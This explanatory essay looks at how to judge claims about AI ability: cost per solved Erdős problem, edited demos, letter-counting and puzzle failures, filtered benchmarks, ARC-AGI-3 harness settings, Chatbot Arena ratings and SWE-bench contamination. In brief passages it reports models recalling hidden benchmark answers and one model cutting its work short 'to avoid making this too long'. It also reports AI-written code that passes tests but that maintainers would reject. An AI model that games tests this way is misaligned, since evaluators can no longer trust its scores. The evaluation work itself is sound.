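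To measure the cost per proved problem, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran several versions of their system again on the nine problems it had already solved, and calculated what the successful runs cost. *h1* (2026), which reports its own costs in the same way, describes the figure as "conditional on success". The DeepMind paper says that its costs leave out the search through all 353 problems, which it calls "a significant computational investment". So a few hundred dollars is roughly what it costs to solve a problem if you already know that the system can solve it.

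The difference could be large. If each of the 353 searches had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine solutions. The $300 is an assumption, and failed searches may well have cost more than successful ones because they ran until they reached the limit.

Adamczewski and Bloom included the failures in their own figure. They allowed $300 for each of 68 hard problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved two, so they put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000. The two solutions cost $218 and $247. If they had reported costs as DeepMind did, they could have said that Astra solves important open problems for less than $250 each.

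### Neglected problems, human help and checking

Many problems described as "unsolved for fifty years" never received a serious attempt, as Tao warned in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. The phrase can mislead readers into thinking that generations of mathematicians tried and failed. By early 2026 AI had helped solve about fifty Erdős problems. In *Terence Tao*, an interview from that period, Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that almost all of them had practically no literature. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually without writing anything down.

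The amount published about a problem, especially partial results, is a better measure of its difficulty than its age. One question that DeepMind's system answered, the first part of problem 12, dates from 1970 and had appeared in several earlier papers. Bloom singles out three other problems that AI has solved, numbers 90, 146 and 183, as famous in their fields and the subject of many papers. Number 90 is the unit distance problem, whose solution in May 2026 changed many mathematicians' opinion of AI.

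It is harder to find out how much people contributed. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little headway when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. Price also gave each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until he had something that looked workable. Both techniques involve human work and judgement that the phrase "solved by AI" leaves out, though neither supplies the mathematical idea. A full record of the prompts and discarded answers would let readers judge for themselves, but Adamczewski and Bloom complain that most announced results come without one.

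Tao noticed in January that the problems AI had solved with the least human help tended to have the simplest solutions. He thought this was partly a selection effect, because people can cheaply run an autonomous system on hundreds of obscure problems, many of which have easy answers. On harder problems, people usually planned the strategy and used the model for particular steps.

Then someone has to check the answer. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions himself, and has relied on Barreto to help him find mathematicians who will. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, reported that sites such as Bloom's had received dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, but that no expert had volunteered to check a substantial number of them.

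Lean removes most of this work, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one Erdős meant. DeepMind's system proved versions of problems 125 and 741 that used an unintended meaning of "density", a measure of how common a set of numbers is. The researchers corrected the statements, and the system proved the corrected versions too. A person therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the original question, but that takes far less time than checking the whole proof.

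A long list of announced solutions does not replace these checks. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) treats the claims it gathered from published papers as evidence about the kinds of problems people say AI has solved, not as a definitive count of solved problems.

### Edited demonstrations

Product demonstrations can also hide failed attempts and human help. In December 2023 Google released a video to launch its first Gemini models. The system seemed to watch a person draw a duck, hide a ball under a cup and play rock, paper, scissors, and to talk about these things aloud as they happened. Google later confirmed that its staff had shown the model still images from the footage and typed their prompts. In the video's description, Google said it had shortened the answers and reduced the delays.

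The company also published some of the real prompts. For rock, paper, scissors, the staff had shown Gemini pictures of the hand gestures and hinted that it was a game. Gemini could recognise the game from pictures and a hint, a respectable result in 2023, but the video gave viewers the impression that it could follow live events and join in without being told what to look for.

Even an unedited demonstration may be the best of many takes. If a product works one time in five and the company films ten takes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. A viewer who wants to know how well the product works should ask how many takes there were or, better, try the product on a task the company didn't choose.

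### Why a low success rate can still be valuable

Enthusiasts can fairly reply to much of this that a system that fails 98% of the time may still be extremely useful. Tao made this point in the same post where he warned about reporting bias. With more than 600 open problems, a success rate of 1% or 2% still gave an "impressively large" number of real contributions. A company can run 600 copies of a model at once, while no mathematician could work seriously on 600 problems in a month.

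Patel went further in their interview, saying that once an AI system reaches a certain level, it can solve every problem at that level, whereas nobody can make a million copies of a good mathematician. Tao agreed that AI was strong on breadth and human experts on depth, and thought mathematicians should design much larger collections of problems to take advantage of this. He also expected AI to make large experiments possible in mathematics, such as testing two methods of proof on a thousand problems to see which works more often.

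How much a low success rate matters depends mainly on the cost of recognising a success:

expected cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, each solution cost only about $10,000 because Lean checked the attempts for almost nothing. They suggest that this may be modest for an important open problem. If checking each of the 68 attempts had taken $1,000 worth of an expert's time, the cost per solution would have risen to about $44,000. For work that no program can check, such as legal advice, a low success rate usually makes AI impractical, because a client would have to pay a lawyer to read dozens of bad answers to find a good one.

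Research mathematics without Lean is somewhere in between. In a 2026 test on ten research problems whose solutions nobody had posted online, six or seven got an essentially correct answer from at least one AI system, but Scientific American reported that the models also produced "copious amounts of garbage" for people to sort through. Failed attempts can still be useful. Mathematicians who worked with DeepMind's system said that its unfinished proofs had helped them understand their problems better, because Lean had marked exactly which steps were missing.

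The sceptics' arithmetic therefore shows only that an announced success is poor evidence of what will happen when an ordinary user tries a new problem, which is less than many of them conclude from it. The successes may still be valuable, and the system may still be a good investment for someone who can run it many times and check the results easily.

### How quickly the rates went out of date

A success rate describes particular models at a particular time. In the interview with Patel, Tao agreed that progress on the Erdős problems seemed to have reached a plateau. For about a month AI had been solving some of them by itself, but that had stopped, "not for lack of trying". He knew of three separate attempts to run leading models on every problem on the list, and none had produced another purely AI solution. Tao compared the models to machines that could jump two metres in the dark among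 cliffs of unknown height, and said they had already found all the low cliffs. He thought a few more problems might be solved after the next big advance.

He also predicted that AI might get lucky with a few famous problems, and that people who then tried it on their own favourite problems would still find that it succeeded only 1% or 2% of the time.

The advances came within months:

- That spring, Price used ChatGPT to solve problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. According to Nature, its strategy surprised specialists.
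- On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. The model found a counterexample with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.
- In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.
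- On 1 August, OpenAI released ten more results from its Astra model, including solutions to three Erdős problems.
- In November, Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Aaronson and Marcus both reported.

Nine mathematicians examined the unit distance result in a companion paper. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, "without any hesitation". Within days, mathematicians were using related techniques on other important problems.

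These results settle several existence claims, however many unreported failures lie behind them, but success rates on hard problems remained low. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, published in September, GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 problems (3%). That rate understates progress since January, because the January successes were mostly on easy and neglected problems, while Bloom had chosen the 68 in advance as the most interesting and apparently difficult ones still open. Epoch AI, the research group that ran the test with him, reports his estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that quality.

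Four slightly older models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, solved none of the 68 problems. Astra solved two, and luck is a poor explanation for the difference because it solved both every time it tried. Another model with the same ability would almost certainly have solved at least one of them. If we knew only the totals, the difference could easily be luck.

With larger budgets and more attempts, Astra solved another three problems from the list. One was problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". Astra disproved the limit Erdős had conjectured on how tightly whole numbers can be packed if every selection of them must add up to a different total. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, and 63 of the 68 conjectures remained unsolved.

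Tao's prediction has therefore held up quite well, since models solved famous problems while still failing on most hard ones. But the plateau he described lasted only a few months. A sceptic who quotes the January success rate at the end of 2026 is describing models that are several generations out of date. The Riemann proof, which enthusiasts quote, still doesn't show how often current models succeed.

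## Judging a publicised failure: which model, which question, and does it persist

A company that announces a solved problem may not mention hundreds of failed attempts, and someone who posts a foolish answer may not mention hundreds of good ones. A reader who comes across such a failure can ask five questions about it, starting with the quickest to answer:

1. Which model gave the answer, and in what setting? A free version, or one without web search, may fail where the best version succeeds.
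2. How did someone find the question? One that a user needed answered is better evidence about ordinary use than one that somebody found by trying fifty.
3. Does the model fail again, and on a reworded question? Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a single failure may not recur. Ten failures in ten separate attempts would make it about 95% certain that the rate on that question is above 74%.
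4. Do people fail it too?
5. Does the next model still fail it?

### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

In 2024, most language models answered two when people asked them how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). The correct answer is three.

The usual explanation is that the models don't receive text as letters. Software splits the text into tokens, which are common sequences of letters, and gives the model a number for each one. It might split "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". To count the r's, the model must have learned that the second token contains one and the third contains two, but its training text rarely spells words out.

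That explanation is incomplete. GPT-4o gave the right answer if the user asked it to list the letters and then count the r's in the list. So it could spell the word, but didn't use the spelling when it answered immediately. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) noted that some researchers disputed the token theory and that the cause was still poorly understood.

Models miscounted letters in many words, not just "strawberry". *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested models on 500 randomly chosen words and found that all of them struggled with simple counting questions. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on counting the r's in 7,790 words, and it often failed. The sceptics had found a real weakness that people don't share, since a child can do this easily.

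But people kept using the example after newer models had replaced the ones it described. OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering, got "strawberry" right in 2024, though it took about 22 seconds. In April 2026, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* still reported that language models were unreliable at counting letters, with accuracy close to the 33% expected from guessing. Its models included Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, all from 2024, and the two it presented as typical were small. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly gave the same answer, usually "1", whatever the word.

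None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so they can't show whether those models still have the weakness. A test of those models should use words other than the publicised one, because a developer can easily train a model to answer one famous question.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers published a more careful study of failure, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. They chose these puzzles partly because models may have seen the questions in published mathematics tests during training.

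One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks. Each model attempted each puzzle 25 times at each size, and a program checked every move.

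The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also started writing less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle made little difference. Claude made about 100 correct moves on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but typically went wrong by the fourth or fifth move of a River Crossing puzzle that needed only 11.

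Gary Marcus responded to the study in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. Willison saw the study as a more thorough version of the usual trick questions, and thought it got more attention than it deserved because of its title.

### The objections and Apple's reply

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a 12-disk solution but not a 13-disk one. The limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where a solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models were choosing to stop early. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

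In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that on eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and that an illegal move at that point is a mistake, not a decision to save space. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested puzzles of up to eight disks and found that the length limit never cut an answer short.

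Lawsen's second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, yet Apple had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. The Apple team dropped these puzzles too, but pointed out that the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles. In the river-crossing puzzles, it reliably got as many as 100 pairs across in a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat that held three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still failed at around eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time.

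Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. The Apple team compared this to a student in a mathematics exam who says that software could do the integration. Both arguments are reasonable, but the Apple study measured whether a model could carry out a long procedure unaided, while Lawsen measured whether it could state the procedure. A correct program is only weak evidence of understanding, because the task is a standard exercise that the models had probably seen in training.

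### Why a sudden collapse need not mean a sudden loss of ability

If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the other moves, it gets all n moves right with probability p^n.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 99% accuracy per move | Chance of a perfect solution at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
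| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost zero | 2% |

At 99% accuracy per move, the model nearly always fails by eight disks, although it is no worse at any single move than it was with five. Its first mistake comes after about 100 moves on average, roughly where Apple found the first mistakes on ten disks. The formula doesn't explain why Claude sometimes failed earlier with 12 disks than with ten.

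Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle and again found sudden collapses. They argued that a system that was really reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But their paper contains the same formula, which produces an abrupt collapse from a constant error rate, so we can't use the shape of the curve to determine whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns.

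If small errors are the problem, catching each one should solve it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves by giving each move to a separate call to a model and taking votes on the answers. This shows that people can build systems with language models that avoid the collapse, but not that a model could do so alone, because the software around the model handled the voting and bookkeeping.

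Apple's narrower conclusion still holds, that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures by themselves, even when given the method and enough room to finish. It doesn't follow that their thinking was an illusion, as the title claims. Marcus himself conceded that many people make mistakes with eight disks, and nobody concludes that those people can't reason. He added that people invented computers to do such tasks without mistakes. That is a fair standard for a machine, but it isn't the one we use to judge whether people can reason.

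### Tests made of questions that models fail

Some benchmarks are deliberately built from questions that models fail. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, with about 2,500 difficult questions from experts in many fields. The organisers tested each proposed question on several leading models and generally rejected it if the models could answer it. This selection made low scores inevitable, and the first published scores were below 10%.

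Suppose a model always gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, always gets 100 wrong, and gets the other 100 right half the time. Its average score is 85%. Someone asks it each question once and keeps the ones it fails, about 150. Its score on those questions is 0%. If it tries them again, it will get about 25 right, a score of about 17%, without having improved.

Suppose the next model answers all the questions that the old one answered only sometimes, and 25 of the 100 that the old one always failed. The score rises from 85% to 92.5% on the full set and from 0% to 50% on the filtered set, so the same progress looks much larger on the filtered set.

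Filtering exaggerates both the weakness of the first models and the speed of later progress, so it gives sceptics and then enthusiasts a misleading number to cite. The models used in the filtering would also score lower than a rival that is just as good overall but makes different mistakes.

By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed exam scores of 57.2% for its new model and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both models could use tools, which the first models tested could not. The newer models do answer many questions that the older ones got wrong, but the rise from under 10% doesn't measure how much they have improved at answering questions in general. Readers should check for the same filtering when agents score badly on a collection of job tasks.

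Filtered tests are still useful, because a benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score 98% on it, and test makers need hard questions to see what remains difficult. A fairer test would also include a random sample from the unfiltered pool and report both scores.

### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 99.9%

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation looks for tasks that people can learn easily and current AI can't, so it expects AI to score low at first. But it set the difficulty by testing people, who can solve every game.

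A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

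By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Its developers were puzzled that a model that had solved open mathematical problems could barely play simple games, so they studied its attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that connected the model to the games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the game's record once the record grew too long.

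OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. This is a fairer comparison than the often-quoted 100%, because people who solve a game don't all solve it efficiently.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reported two main scores. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, in which a model from any company keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's memory settings. OpenAI put the higher score in its announcement and explained the harness in a footnote.

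Each was the highest of six scores, one for each level of reasoning effort. With OpenAI's settings the level hardly mattered, because the lowest score was 96.7%. With the standard harness, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so someone who wanted to make Astra look weak could truthfully have reported 17.5%.

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, though the article drew attention to the gap between the two main scores. The harness didn't contain solutions to the games, and the previous model reached only 38.3% on the public set with similar settings. Under the standard harness alone, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September. The model was much better under either harness, and the earliest scores had understated what models could do when they could remember their own reasoning.

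With OpenAI's memory settings, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. The comparison favoured people, because for each level it counted only those who had completed it. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. It called the result a "step-function change", but stressed that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

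Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive and felt vindicated. He had long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra's notes contained them. He thought the key question was how robust this ability was. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that by December a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with OpenAI's settings. In a separate competition for open-source systems that run offline, the winning team scored 72.56%, so strong results were no longer confined to the big companies' models.

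### When the worst case matters more than the average

A publicised failure can matter even if the next model will fix it. Sceptics rightly point out that people have to use the models that exist now, and that in some jobs the worst errors matter more than the average. Suppose one system makes a mistake that costs $10 in 1% of cases, and another makes a mistake that costs $50,000 in 0.1% of cases. Over 1,000 cases, the first system's mistakes will cost about $100 and the second's about $50,000, although the second is right more often.

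Rare disasters are also easy to miss in testing. A system that fails badly once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a disaster. One confirmed disaster can therefore be strong evidence of a higher failure rate. The chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 uses is about 1% if the true rate is one in a million, but 63% if it is one in 10,000. A disaster favours the higher rate by about 63 to one, provided somebody has counted the uses and would have heard of any disaster.

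Strange errors also make AI harder to supervise. A manager usually knows which tasks a new employee will find difficult and checks those most carefully. If an AI system can solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one, the manager may miss the error because they didn't check the easy one.

A strange failure can also reveal how a system works. Many people learned about tokens from the "strawberry" error, and poor early scores on ARC-AGI-3 led OpenAI to find that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that models did worse on River Crossing than on the much longer Tower of Hanoi because they had seen fewer examples of it in training. If so, the models were relying partly on familiarity. A researcher could test this with unfamiliar puzzles of the same length.

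### How to show that a failure is systematic

A failure is systematic if a model keeps going wrong on the same kind of input for the same reason. Researchers can separate systematic errors from random slips by asking the model the same question many times and taking a majority vote. If a model gets a step wrong 8% of the time at random, a vote over nine attempts is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the same vote raises the error rate to 73%.

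Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found both patterns when they gave models the puzzles one move at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step. On the checkers puzzle it made almost no errors on most steps, but on large boards it got a few "hard steps" wrong more than half the time. Voting could not correct these errors, so they were systematic. Asking the model to plan several moves ahead often corrected them, which suggests that it could find the right move but tended to miss it when planning only one move ahead.

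A sceptic who thinks a publicised failure is systematic should predict which other questions the model will fail, and test it on new examples chosen before anyone has seen its answers. The test should also include similar questions that the model ought to get right if the sceptic's explanation is correct. For letter counting, that might mean asking how many r's are in each of a hundred new words, then asking again with the letters separated by spaces. If the model fails the first set and passes the second, the problem is probably how it reads the words. If it fails both, it may be bad at counting.

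Even a systematic failure may occur in only one model. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps of the same checkers puzzle were largely different for different models. A claim that language models in general can't do something therefore requires evidence of the same failure in models from several developers, including the newest models, run with settings that give them a fair chance to succeed.

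## Judging a benchmark score: who chose the test and what passing means

Benchmarks are less open to cherry-picking than publicised successes and failures, because their makers set the questions before the models answer them. But a company still chooses which benchmarks to report, which harness to use and how many attempts to allow, and the benchmark's makers decide what counts as a pass. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the usual gap between rival models.

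### Which scores a company reports

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with scores of 98% on Tier 4 of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 100% on ExploitBench and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Readers can't tell from a list like this how the model did on tests the company left out. Suppose a company runs its own model and an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks. Luck alone will put its model ahead on about ten, and a chart of only those ten would show it winning every time.

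The scores that companies do publish are usually close to what outsiders get. Epoch AI compared developers' own figures for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with the results of its own runs. Google had reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch got 84.8%. Mistral's figure for one of its models, 48.6%, was lower than Epoch's 51.3%. Differences of this size are mostly luck, which statisticians measure with the standard error:

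standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of questions. For a score of 85% on 198 questions, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. A score falls within two standard errors of the model's true level about 95% of the time, so a lead of two or three points on this test is only weak evidence that one model is better. Epoch checked only one model per developer, on one benchmark.

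### Harness, settings and attempts

The harness matters more when the benchmark tests agents. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) reported a larger difference. A version of DeepSeek's R1 model scored 33% with their tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different harness. Some models often couldn't use Brand and Denain's tools, and failed the task each time that happened.

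Scores from a standard harness are better for comparing models, while scores from the developer's own product are more useful for finding out how much a model can do. Comparing one company's best setup with a rival's standard one is misleading.

Some harnesses also generate several solutions and submit the one that looks best. That is a legitimate way to build a product, but it costs more, and people who use coding tools normally see the first attempt. Brand and Denain therefore recommend looking at the score for a single attempt.

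Even the number of questions can vary. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, because of technical difficulties with the rest. If a model solved 70% of those 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be about 67%.

### Twenty-seven versions of one model

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players by whom they beat. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only one version's rating. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference version, the model that then became public appeared in second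 place.

Choosing the best of many ratings inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating is the model's true level plus some luck, and the company picks the luckiest. A single rating has a 97.7% chance of being less than two standard errors too high. The chance that this is true of all 27 ratings is 0.977 to the 27th power, or about 54%. So the best rating has a 46% chance of being more than two standard errors too high, and on average it is too high by almost exactly two standard errors.

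| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best rating, in standard errors | Excess in points if the standard error is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Ten points is a realistic standard error for a model with few votes. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for the AI company Cohere, entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One was rated 1069 and the other 1052, each with a margin of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. A model with a 20-point lead would still win only about 53 of every 100 votes against the lower-rated one.

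Arena, the organisation behind the site, replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company benefits from noise if it can pick the higher of two ratings. Arena also estimated the advantage at only about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. This figure fits the table if the standard error is about five points, which is plausible with more votes.

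Arena added that the advantage fades as new visitors vote. If the first 3,000 votes left a model's rating 11 points too high, another 3,000 would roughly halve the error. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena promised to mark the model's rating as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. It also said any developer could test privately, though Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory doing so.

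Luck is probably the smaller part of the benefit, because real versions differ from one another. Cohere's two candidates for a larger model got 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Arena thinks it is good that the site helps companies find their best version. But the version that Arena's voters like best may not be the most accurate or the most useful for work. Willison was disappointed that in its first reply Arena ignored the incentive to game the ranking. He pointed out that the unpublished ratings would also have helped people judge how well each company builds models.

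Companies with many models on the site also collect more of its users' requests, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more of these requests, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, which the paper's summary gives as a relative gain of 112%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed requests and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can train for that test, but not how much the same training would raise a rating from human voters.

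### SWE-bench Verified and the answers models had seen

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of a problem and the project's code from before the problem was fixed. It changes the code, and a program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers checked 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed the ones that looked unfair.

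Most of the problems are small. Nearly half come from one project, Django, which programmers use to build websites. The engineers estimated that about 90% would take an experienced colleague less than an hour. Those estimates may be too low. When engineers fixed four of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

The projects are public, and half of the problems date from 2020 or earlier, so a model may have been trained on the solutions, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave evidence of it in models from three companies. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recall details of the original fixes for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification code. In another case, the hidden tests required a setting called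 "edit_only" that the problem description never mentioned, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes.

OpenAI had another model question each of the three models for up to 15 turns per problem, and published some of the clearest examples. These show that all three models had been trained on some of the answers, but they don't show how many points contamination added to any model's score.

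New questions are a better check. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI tested models on Slay the Spire, a nearly ten-year-old strategy video game that the models have a lot of information about. Epoch then tested them on the sequel, released in 2026. At the highest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's highest difficulty is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but information about the old game can't fully explain Astra's success.

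### Tests that reject correct answers

OpenAI's second reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was that many of its tests were unfair. Its engineers examined 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. One accepted only solutions containing a function named "get_annotation", although a programmer could fix the problem without it. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

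The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems that OpenAI picked as the hardest for its model, not of the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. The year before, Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% after inspecting 40 of the problems that the five leading systems all failed.

If no model could legitimately pass any of those 82 problems, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so there was little room left to measure progress. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which first made the company suspect contamination. Because unfair tests lower a score and contamination raises it, nobody can tell from the total how large either effect is.

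OpenAI had a possible motive for abandoning the benchmark, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI published examples that outsiders can check, and it later withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. The best score on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the 30% estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks, which is possible because some tests accepted incomplete work.

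In other subjects too, faulty questions can make a model look worse than it is. Stanford University (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second place in one comparison after researchers corrected the benchmark. Errors can also be common in difficult benchmarks. FrontierMath needed corrections to 42% of its problems, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

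### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

Maintainers of open-source projects review proposed changes and merge the good ones into the shared code. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes that five AI models had written for the benchmark. Most of the changes had passed the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed, even after METR allowed for noise in their decisions.

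To measure that noise, METR included 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from people, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. Reviewers differ over style, and a single "no" doesn't prove that code is bad. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate:

adjusted rate = share of AI changes accepted ÷ 0.68

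Suppose 50 out of 100 AI changes are as good as the human ones and the rest are bad. If maintainers accept 68% of the good changes and none of the bad ones, they will accept 34 of the 100. Dividing 34% by 0.68 gives the correct figure, 50%. If they also accept some bad changes, the adjusted rate will be too high.

The human rate is uncertain because it is based on only 47 changes. Wilson's method gives a range of about 54% to 80%, so an AI acceptance rate of 34% could correspond to an adjusted rate of 43% to 63%. METR left this uncertainty out of its published margins. On average, the models' benchmark scores were 24 points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates and 35 points higher than their unadjusted ones. The human rate alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

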